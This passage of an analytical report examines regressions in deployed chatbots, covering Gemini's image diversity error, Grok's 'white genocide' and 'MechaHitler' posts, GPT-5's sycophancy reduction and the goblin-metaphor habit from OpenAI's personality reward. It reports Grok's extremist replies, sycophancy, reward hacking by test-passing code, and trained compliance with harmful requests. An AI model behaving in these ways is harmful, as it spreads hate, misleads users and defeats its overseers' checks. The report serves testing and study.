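Critics, including Musk, called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and pointed out that the errors people were posting all replaced white people with others or left them out. Fortune (2024) read Pichai's memo as an admission that Google had shown favoritism toward ethnic minorities, although the passage it quoted said only that the responses had "shown bias". The full memo, which appears in The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024), also concerned text responses, which Raghavan's account of the image tuning cannot explain.

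Google said it had applied a reasonable rule too widely. The pictures of Nazis are the best evidence for this. A rule that adds variety to every picture of people would put people of color in Nazi uniforms, but nobody who wanted to favor them would choose to do so.

Both readings can be partly right. Google made a value judgment when it chose to correct one kind of stereotype, and an engineering mistake when it failed to limit the correction. A critic can accept that nobody at Google wanted the Nazi pictures and still argue that a staff with more varied politics would have tested a request for pictures of the Founding Fathers before launch.

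A simple experiment could have shown how far a scope error explains the pictures. A tester could have asked Gemini for historical groups that were not white, such as samurai or Zulu warriors. If the rule simply had no limits, people of other races should appear among the samurai about as often as among the Founding Fathers. If Gemini altered only the white groups, the missing limit would not fully explain the pictures. The tester could also have requested a white family, a Black family and an Asian family many times each and compared the refusal rates. Raghavan gave no such counts, and the viral posts cannot replace them because critics were mostly asking for pictures of white people.

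### Measuring the cost of a diversity instruction

Wan and colleagues measured how adding a diversity instruction to a request for a historical picture changes the result. They could not include Gemini because Google had paused the feature, so they tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion.

Their benchmark has 756 items, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each consists of a historical event, a group of people who took part, and a record of their race or sex. The researchers had GPT-4o propose the events, retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and had GPT-4o label the groups from those passages. Two people checked 130 items and found about 93% of the labels correct.

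Each image model then drew the faces of people from the group, with and without a diversity instruction. A program called FairFace found the faces and assigned each to one of seven racial categories. For each picture, the researchers calculated the share of the seven categories that the model correctly included or left out. Suppose everyone at an event was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes white people and leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%, even though it adds two groups who weren't there.

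The table gives DALL-E 3's results on race. Wan and colleagues report the surplus of groups as a share of the seven categories, and the last column converts it to a number of groups.

| Words added to the request | Most common group right | Groups present or absent right | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asking for people from diverse racial groups | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
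| Stating that anyone can belong to the group, whatever their race | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Diverse racial groups, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can belong, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either instruction lowered DALL-E 3's figure in the third column by about eight percentage points. But the model was already adding more than one group per picture even without a request for diversity, so an instruction like this worsens an existing weakness. Some of those extra groups may be FairFace errors, since each face it misclassifies can look like an extra group.

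The paper's headline figure is much larger, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, but it averages DALL-E 3's increases on race and sex. The increases on race were about 50% and 63%, while both increases on sex were above 300%, partly because the starting value was so low. One of DALL-E 3's rows on sex also matches Stable Diffusion's in all four scores, which looks like a copying error. The figures on race are therefore safer to use.

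The instructions increased diversity in 54.7% of the cases about race. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all the cases about race. In the rest of the more diverse pictures, accuracy held steady or improved, perhaps because the original picture had left out people who were really there.

The last two rows of the table show the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose. Before DALL-E 3 draws anything, a language model reads retrieved passages about the event and adds the relevant facts to the request. This made the pictures more accurate than they had been without any diversity instruction. The result may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers retrieved the facts from Wikipedia by the same process they had used to write the answer key. Telling a language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, was less reliable. It returned accuracy on race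 roughly to its level without the diversity instruction, but much of the loss in accuracy on sex remained. In some cases the language model correctly worked out that only men had taken part, then planned how to change that in the picture.

We can't estimate from these results how large the effect was in Gemini, because nobody outside Google knows what instruction Gemini used, if it used one. In the study, the request asked for diversity, so a model that drew a diverse Constitutional Convention was following the request. The fault lies with whoever adds such wording without first checking what the picture is about.

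### Three requests with different pass conditions

Raghavan's post contains nearly everything a tester would need, because it gives an example of each kind of request and describes the right result.

| Kind of request | Example | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| No group named | A person walking a dog | A batch of pictures shows a range of people |
| Group named | A white veterinarian with a dog; a Black teacher in a classroom | Every picture shows the named group, and Gemini refuses no group more often than another |
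| Historical setting | The Founding Fathers | The people match the historical record |

The condition for open-ended requests has to apply to a batch of images, because a picture of one person can't show a range. The batch can be small. If a model draws women half the time, the chance of getting 20 men in 20 images is about one in a million, so that result is strong evidence that the model draws women less often than that.

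Each kind of request also needs its own pass mark. Suppose a test set contains 90 open-ended requests and 10 historical ones. A model that adds variety to everything could fail all 10 historical requests and still score 90%. Testing only historical requests wouldn't be enough either, because a model that never adds variety could get the Founding Fathers right and still draw every doctor as a white man.

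The historical requests should include groups that were racially mixed, such as Union soldiers in the American Civil War, or a model could pass by drawing everyone in the past as white. They should also come from several continents, so that the test can detect a rule that affects only some groups. Someone also has to decide in advance which condition takes priority when two conflict. For example, a user who asks for Black Founding Fathers for a theater poster has named both a group and a historical setting, and presumably knows what the real ones looked like, so it seems sensible to follow the user's explicit choice.

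A few dozen requests of this kind would probably have revealed the problem before launch, since many users ran into it independently. Google has not said whether anyone there tried them. A tester could check for the refusals with the same pairs of harmless and harmful requests used to test for over-refusal.

### Grok in May 2025

Grok answers questions on the social network X when a user types "@grok" in a post. On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. When the account of a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then wrote about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It did the same in reply to a video of a cat drinking water.

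The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then said that at about 3:15 a.m. on the day of the replies, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the person had got around its review process for prompt changes.

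xAI did not name the person or quote the instruction, so its account remains unverified. It does fit what people saw. The model reads its system prompt before every reply, whether the post is about South Africa or baseball. If the instruction did not say when the topic was relevant, or said so unclearly, the model could have treated it as part of every answer. Whoever wrote it clearly wanted to change what Grok said about South Africa, but probably did not want it in replies about baseball.

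xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to review changes more strictly, and to monitor Grok around the clock. All of these measures bear on what happened two months later.

### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and in early July he announced an improved version. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that xAI added new lines to the published prompt on July 6. Fortune (2025) compared them with the May version, which had warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. The new lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

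On Tuesday, July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* quotes a post in which Grok accused someone of celebrating the deaths of children in a Texas flood and hinted that the person's surname explained it. X removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt late that day, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*.

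Late on Friday, July 11, xAI (2025) gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated code that prepares the input for Grok on X, and the update accidentally added a block of retired instructions. Staff saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but Grok kept replying for at least three more hours, until xAI switched it off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

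Most of the block's eleven instructions were mundane, such as answering in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI blamed three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to continue in the spirit of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

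The line about tone is good advice in most threads, since a chatbot that answers jokes with jokes and sad posts gently is more pleasant than one that always sounds the same, but in a thread full of antisemitic posts it leads Grok to write more of them. Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" is consistent with this. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, which compliance cannot explain unless earlier posts in those threads had set the tone.

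### How well xAI's explanation holds up

xAI found the three lines by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and observing what changed. OpenAI reported no such experiment for the GPT-4o update, so in this respect xAI's diagnosis is more thorough. But it published no figures, such as the share of test threads that still produced extremist replies after each line was gone.

It also did not describe how it combined the lines, which can change the result. Suppose the line about tone and the line about being engaging could each cause the fault alone. If staff removed only one at a time, the other would still cause the fault, and both would appear harmless. To rule this out for three lines, staff would have to run the same threads under all 2³ = 8 combinations. All eleven lines would require 2¹¹ = 2,048. A more practical plan is to remove each line from the full prompt and also to add each one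 alone to a clean prompt.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the block was ever in use. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so it could differ from what the model received. The block also includes a line about not blindly deferring to "mainstream authority or media", which supports xAI's claim that the instructions were old because it closely resembles Fortune's description of the prompt from May.

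Before xAI released its statement, Willison (2025) guessed in *Grok 4* that the July 6 lines in the published prompt were to blame. The timing is some evidence against this, because those lines had been in the prompt for more than a day before the old block went live, and the worst replies came after that. However, Fortune's source dated the change to the published prompt to Monday, July 7. If he was right, the two changes were too close together for the timing to show which was responsible. They could also have caused the replies together.

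The published changes did affect Grok's politics. The Decoder reports that The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under its system prompts from different dates. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, though answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Outsiders can use this method to test a prompt change after the fact if the company has published the prompt. The method cannot test the hidden block, and it reveals little about the extremist posts, which were a far bigger change than a shift to the right.

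Musk had asked for the political shift, so it was not a regression. xAI maintains that the extremist posts were an accident. In an August letter to lawmakers, obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs blamed "a bug, plain and simple." The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is more skeptical and traces the affair to Musk's efforts to build his own views into the model. Both could be true, since the old prompt lines were an attempt to make Grok less deferential.

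It is unclear whether a few lines could have had this effect on a better-trained model. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using Grok's models had a problem. The programmer Ian Bicking objected, in a comment Willison quotes, that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt. If he is right, the prompt set off the behavior, but weak safety training made it possible. Giving the same eleven lines and the same threads to several companies' models would test this. xAI's ablations compared only prompts, so they do not show how much the model contributed.

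### Testing the scope of an instruction

Google and xAI each gave a chatbot a short, general instruction, or trained in something equivalent, to handle a particular situation. The instruction was useful or at least harmless there, but nothing limited it to that situation, so it caused problems in others the companies had apparently not considered. Anthropic later had a similar problem with a word limit in Claude Code's system prompt.

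A tester can look for this by running the same requests with and without the instruction. They should include some whose answers the instruction should change, some whose answers it should leave alone, and some where following it would do harm. For the line about tone, these could be a friendly joke, a question about tax, and a thread of racist posts. The instruction passes only if it makes the joke funnier, leaves the tax answer as accurate as before, and doesn't lead Grok to join in the racism.

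Testing Grok on almost any set of ordinary posts would have revealed the May fault, since a single question about baseball was enough to trigger it. A test that sent one polite question at a time would have missed the July fault, because the harmful tone came from other people's earlier posts in the thread. After the July incident, xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the fault to confirm that its fix worked.

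xAI says it had tests before July as well. Its statement describes trials of each new model, first by itself and then connected to X, with the system prompt and a range of user personas. But the update of July 7 changed only the code around the model. The statement doesn't say whether xAI ran the tests on that update and they failed to show the problem, or whether it did not run them because there was no new model. This was close to what Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) had asked in a letter from lawmakers, which requested a list of the tests that xAI completes before it deploys an update to Grok.

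Another safeguard takes much less work and needs no judgment about behavior. Just before the prompt reaches the model, a program can compare the complete text with the version that staff approved and raise an alarm if they differ. It would have immediately flagged the eleven unexpected lines in July. It might also have caught the unauthorized change in May, unless the person who bypassed the review could have altered the approved version too. It would not have helped with the published lines of July 6, because xAI had approved them.

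When a test shows that an instruction is too broad, developers can add a condition, but it will cover only the cases somebody has thought of. xAI revised the line about politically incorrect claims so that it again encouraged them but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the incident, soon produced new cases. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first.

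xAI adjusted the prompt again by July 15, as Willison (2025) reports, adding that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis. The Decoder (2025) quotes a comment in the prompt from a few days earlier, in which xAI's developers wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

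## Personality training that spread or overshot: GPT-5's tone and the goblin metaphors

A correction can also overshoot when a company builds it into a model's training. After the flattery of April 2025, OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to flatter less, and many users found it cold. OpenAI then made ChatGPT warmer, and by November some users complained that it was overfamiliar. While investigating those complaints, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had also started mentioning goblins more often, and later traced this to the training of one optional personality.

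### How OpenAI reduced flattery in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. This time the company addressed sycophancy in post-training, by scoring how sycophantic the model's answers to realistic conversations were and using the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of prompts likely to draw out flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes this improvement as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

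These reductions are large, but OpenAI did the scoring itself. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader detects.

The scores also don't show whether the answers were still friendly. If a user writes that they are worn out and want to quit their job, "That sounds exhausting" is sympathetic, while "You're absolutely right to quit" endorses a decision the chatbot knows little about. A grader that marks down both replies would teach the model to drop the sympathy along with the endorsement. OpenAI has not said this happened, but it warned at launch that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction.

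### Why users called it cold

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT with no transition period. Users protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14. Two researchers labelled each post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user didn't care whether GPT-5 was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes." Some users called it less creative and less reliable on complex jobs.

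The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a hashtag for saving GPT-4o are unhappy about losing it, so the study shows what the protesters objected to but not how many users agreed with them. Many objected to having no choice, which would have been a fair complaint even if GPT-5 had been better in every way.

A broken router on launch day also affected people's first impressions of GPT-5. The router is a program that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. Sam Altman wrote on August 8, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, that the router had been broken for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) puts the router at the center of the backlash. The fault could explain poor answers on the first day, but the complaints about tone continued after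 OpenAI had repaired it.

OpenAI responded quickly. Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was available by default to all paying users (Willison, 2025). Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

### A regression for some users

GPT-5 was an improvement by OpenAI's written standard, which discourages sycophancy. But people who had used GPT-4o for company or creative work liked GPT-5's answers to the same requests less. Whether this was a behavioral regression depends on what OpenAI intended. OpenAI meant to make the model less "effusively agreeable" and to reduce unnecessary emojis. It probably did not mean to make the model so formal, since it changed the tone within days of hearing the complaints.

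The update was therefore an improvement in that the model told users they were right less often, as OpenAI intended. It was probably also a regression, because the model lost a friendly tone that OpenAI apparently wanted to keep. Many people would have found it hard to say which of the two they missed.

People's preferences can't settle the matter, because people often like answers that are bad for them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Cheng and others with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they preferred the validating chatbots and trusted them more.

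Side-by-side comparisons suggest opinion was closely divided. Evaluators working for Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI models, preferred GPT-4o in 48% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 43%, and called 9% a tie. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance with 95% confidence would take about 1,400 independent comparisons. A small group of people can also care a great deal about the difference even when the average is close to a tie.

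*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored the 2,100 replies on six measures of psychological safety. The models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at recognizing that someone was in danger, but their advice was less safe.

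That result is weaker evidence against the users than the paper's title suggests. The 2,100 replies came from only 210 conversations, so the study could have missed a modest difference in empathy. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Finally, a reply can meet a clinical standard for empathy and still sound stiff to a regular user.

The dispute returned when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The company said that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. That percentage understates its appeal, because the total includes free users, who had lost access to GPT-4o the previous August. The remaining users blamed the coldness of its successor, GPT-5.2, partly on guardrails meant to discourage relationships like the ones they had formed with GPT-4o. If they were right, the coldness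 was largely deliberate.

### Replika's change of February 2023

People had reacted similarly to a change in Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, the company removed erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had joined in now answered, "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared users' posts from before and after the update and found more signs of mourning and poorer mental health. People who post about Replika are probably more attached to it than most users, but a comparison over time is still better evidence than a collection of sad posts. In a separate survey of 101 people from Replika forums, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In March, the company let people who had signed up before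 February 1 restore their old companion. The change was deliberate, so it was not a regression, but it showed two years before GPT-5 that changing a chatbot's manner can distress people who are attached to it.

### From too formal to overfamiliar

Later in August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Some people disliked this change too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* describes many angry replies to the announcement. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in its answers.

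OpenAI's test result and the developer's complaint can both be accurate. Wu and colleagues distinguish verbal tics, repeated expressions that add little to the answer, from sycophancy. A tester can find tics by counting phrases, but finding sycophancy requires checking what the model endorsed and whether the facts justified it. A chatbot that opens every answer with "Great question!" and then corrects the user's mistake has a tic but isn't sycophantic in substance.

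A warmer tone can still affect what a model says. The same review describes an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. A company that makes a chatbot friendlier therefore needs to repeat its accuracy tests and include emotional messages in them.

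OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.1, on November 12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) describes the fast version as "warmer by default" and often surprisingly playful. In one example, a stressed user asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 goes straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 begins, "I've got you, Ron". That opening might comfort a lonely user but seem presumptuous to someone who only wanted the list.

OpenAI also expanded the set of optional personalities it had introduced with GPT-5. This is a sensible response to users who want different tones. But the company had to train its models to follow the personalities, and that training caused the next problem.

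### Goblins in the word counts

After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked that the check include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, which might, for example, describe a software bug as a little goblin in the code.

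A rise of 175% means the word had become 2.75 times as common. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If it was one answer in 100,000, few users would have noticed the increase. The company wrote that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and it did not investigate the cause further until several months later.

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, OpenAI's staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time the company broke down the counts by personality. One of these, Nerdy, used a system prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor, enjoy the strangeness of the world and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

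The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. To compare the rates per response, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

On average, a Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, for example, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 200 of them, or 80 per 1,000 responses, and the other 97,500 would have 100, or about 1 per 1,000.

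OpenAI took the concentration in one personality as evidence against a general internet fashion for goblins, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But the personality may not have caused the whole difference, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, which often include goblins. A tester could separate the two explanations by sending the same requests with and without the personality.

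### What the reward favored

OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with those words, as it did in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, responses that mentioned them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI reported 76.2% but not the number of datasets, which affects how convincing the figure is. The smallest number that could produce it is 21, with creatures favored in 16. If the datasets are independent, chance alone would favor creatures in 16 or more of the 21 about once in 75 tries. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. The figure does not measure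 how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can add up when training applies it many thousands of times.

OpenAI says it "unknowingly" gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures such as goblins, probably because they seemed playful, as the Nerdy prompt required. The Nerdy option apparently hadn't changed, since OpenAI announced in November that it would remain as it was. The rise in these metaphors therefore more likely came from training than from new wording in the prompt.

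### How the habit spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without it. To check whether training had spread the habit, the company tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the prompt as training progressed. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

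Two rates can grow by the same factor and remain very different. If goblin mentions rose from 78 to 234 per 10,000 Nerdy responses, and from 1 to 3 per 10,000 other responses, both rates would have tripled and the Nerdy rate would still be 78 times the other. Most of the additional mentions would be in Nerdy responses, but people not using Nerdy would also see three times as many as before.

The habit can spread because each personality is a system prompt given to the same model. Rewarding goblin metaphors under one prompt changes the weights used for all of them. Every rewarded example included the Nerdy prompt, so training did not separate a general habit of using creature metaphors from one limited to that prompt. Unless other training discourages the habit when the prompt is absent, some of it can carry over.

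In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues investigated when this happens. They trained small models to mention goblins in every answer under one system prompt, then measured how often the models did so under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 training prompts, two models and three other behaviors: sycophancy, shorter reasoning and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones), for a total of 120 trained models.

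For each one, they calculated a score for narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in an average of 30% under the others, its narrowness is 60 percentage points. When the behavior is common under the training prompt, a low score means it has spread widely.

The researchers hypothesize that a model has a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that produces something close to that persona should therefore change the model everywhere. To test this, they recorded the model's average internal activity under each prompt before training and measured its distance from the activity under the default. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the trained behavior tended to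 be. Goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", for example, spread broadly. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Correlations don't establish whether the distance causes the difference, so the team also changed the distance. In one experiment, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. They then taught it a new behavior under that prompt. The table gives that behavior's narrowness in percentage points.

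| First stage of training | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful answers made to match the default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful answers made to match an "Angel" persona | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |

Moving the playful prompt closer to the default made all three behaviors spread further, as the hypothesis predicts. Matching the answers to another persona had a smaller effect, though still a considerable one for sycophancy and reward hacking. Some of the spread may therefore come from the extra training rather than from closeness to the default, although matching the "Angel" persona also moved the playful prompt about halfway to the default.

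The experiment supports OpenAI's basic claim that a habit trained under one prompt can appear under others. It is less useful for estimating how far the goblins should have spread in ChatGPT, because Zhao and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and taught the habit through example answers, while OpenAI's began with a reward. In their experiment, a goblin habit learned under a playful prompt also spread only to a fairly narrow range of other prompts. That is consistent with the strong concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality, but it suggests that something else may have helped the habit spread to ordinary answers.

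OpenAI's account describes a second way for the habit to spread. The company reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. If those examples mention goblins, the later model learns to mention them more, and its own answers may become examples for the next round. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

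### Why the goblins returned in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. The company also removed the reward that favored them and filtered out training data containing the words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy option in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

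Employees noticed the goblin metaphors as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Without the condition about relevance, the model might have avoided mentioning animals even when a programmer was writing software for a zoo.

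The public found the instruction in late April in files OpenAI had posted on GitHub. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, it appeared twice in the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that the resulting discussion prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation. OpenAI included a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction if they want the goblin metaphors back.

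An instruction like this can reduce a trained habit without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. The Codex instruction also had no effect on GPT-5.5 outside Codex. Removing the reward and cleaning the training data are more thorough repairs, but they help only models trained afterwards.

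OpenAI has stronger evidence about the cause here than it had for the GPT-4o update, because it compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the goblin metaphors during training. It did not report an ablation, though. Such a test would train the same model without the Nerdy reward and count the metaphors, which would show whether the reward or something else caused the habit. OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" the habit had spread from the personality training.

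The goblin metaphors were clearly a behavioral regression because OpenAI didn't intend them, though their effects were mild. OpenAI admits that one goblin in an answer could be charming. The same process could spread a more harmful habit, such as agreeing with users, and people might take longer to notice it.

Zhao and colleagues propose limiting the spread during training by penalizing the model when its answers under a chosen persona drift from what they were before. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Nobody has shown that it would work as well for style in a model the size of GPT-5.5.

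### Comparing words and style between versions

None of OpenAI's usual evaluations pointed to the goblin metaphors. A test for this kind of change would send the same ordinary requests to the old and new versions, count how many answers contain each word, and list the words whose use changed most. Counting answers rather than total mentions keeps one long story about a goblin from dominating the result. The same method works for other features, such as emojis, headings, opening compliments and offers of further help.

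The test has to measure each personality separately, because an overall count can hide a large change in a rarely used one. Suppose all answers mention goblins at the same rate, and an update then multiplies the rate in Nerdy answers by ten. Nerdy accounts for 2.5% of responses, so the overall rate would rise by only 22.5% (0.025 × 10 + 0.975 × 1 = 1.225). The test also has to cover answers with no personality selected, or it would miss the habit spreading beyond Nerdy.

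OpenAI might have found the source in November 2025 if it had divided its first count this way, because the Nerdy personality had been available since August. That could have left time to clean the training data for GPT-5.5. As with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI would also have needed to compare against a version from before the habit began, since GPT-5.4 already mentioned goblins too often. Testers also need a large number of answers to detect a meaningful change in how often a rare word appears.

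Even with a list of words whose use has changed, someone has to read examples. Wu and colleagues note that a word can be frequent because the subject requires it, and they recommend comparing a model's answers with other writing of the same kind. In OpenAI's case, deleting every training example that mentioned frogs would mostly have removed answers that were really about frogs.

A developer can also test the reward before training starts by taking pairs of answers to the same task that differ mainly in one feature, such as a creature metaphor or an opening compliment, and checking whether the reward scores one higher. OpenAI ran a similar audit after the goblin metaphors had spread. An earlier audit could have shown that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, while the reward was still easy to change.

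To detect that GPT-5 felt cold, OpenAI would have needed more than word counts. It would have needed people who regularly used GPT-4o for different purposes to compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which. The results should be reported separately for each purpose, so that programmers' preference for plain answers doesn't hide the views of people who want comfort. Testers could also rate whether an answer was friendly separately from whether it endorsed something false. That would keep them from mistaking a drop in friendliness for a drop in flattery, or from approving a warmer tone that made the model less accurate.

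Complaints about style continued into the autumn of 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, whose review covers releases up to October 1, OpenAI published a note in September on how GPT-6 Sol and Luna communicate. The note addressed stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unnecessary detail. Its side-by-side examples can show what OpenAI was aiming for, but knowing how often the new models achieve it would require rates over many ordinary requests. The review found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Some users still complained, while others found the prose clearer.

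The same month, the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22 and replaced it three days later with a version meant to repeat itself less, under the same name in its API. A tester who collected answers that week and recorded only the model's name would have mixed the two versions together. Each saved answer therefore needs a date and time as well.

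## Faults in serving and in the product layer: when the model itself has not changed

A dated record of answers is useful even when a provider has not changed a model's weights, because the weights are only part of what produces an answer. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one. Other programs determine which server handles the request, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and how long it reasons before answering. A mistake in any of these programs can make answers worse, and restoring an older version of the model would not fix it.

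### Nonsense from ChatGPT in February 2024

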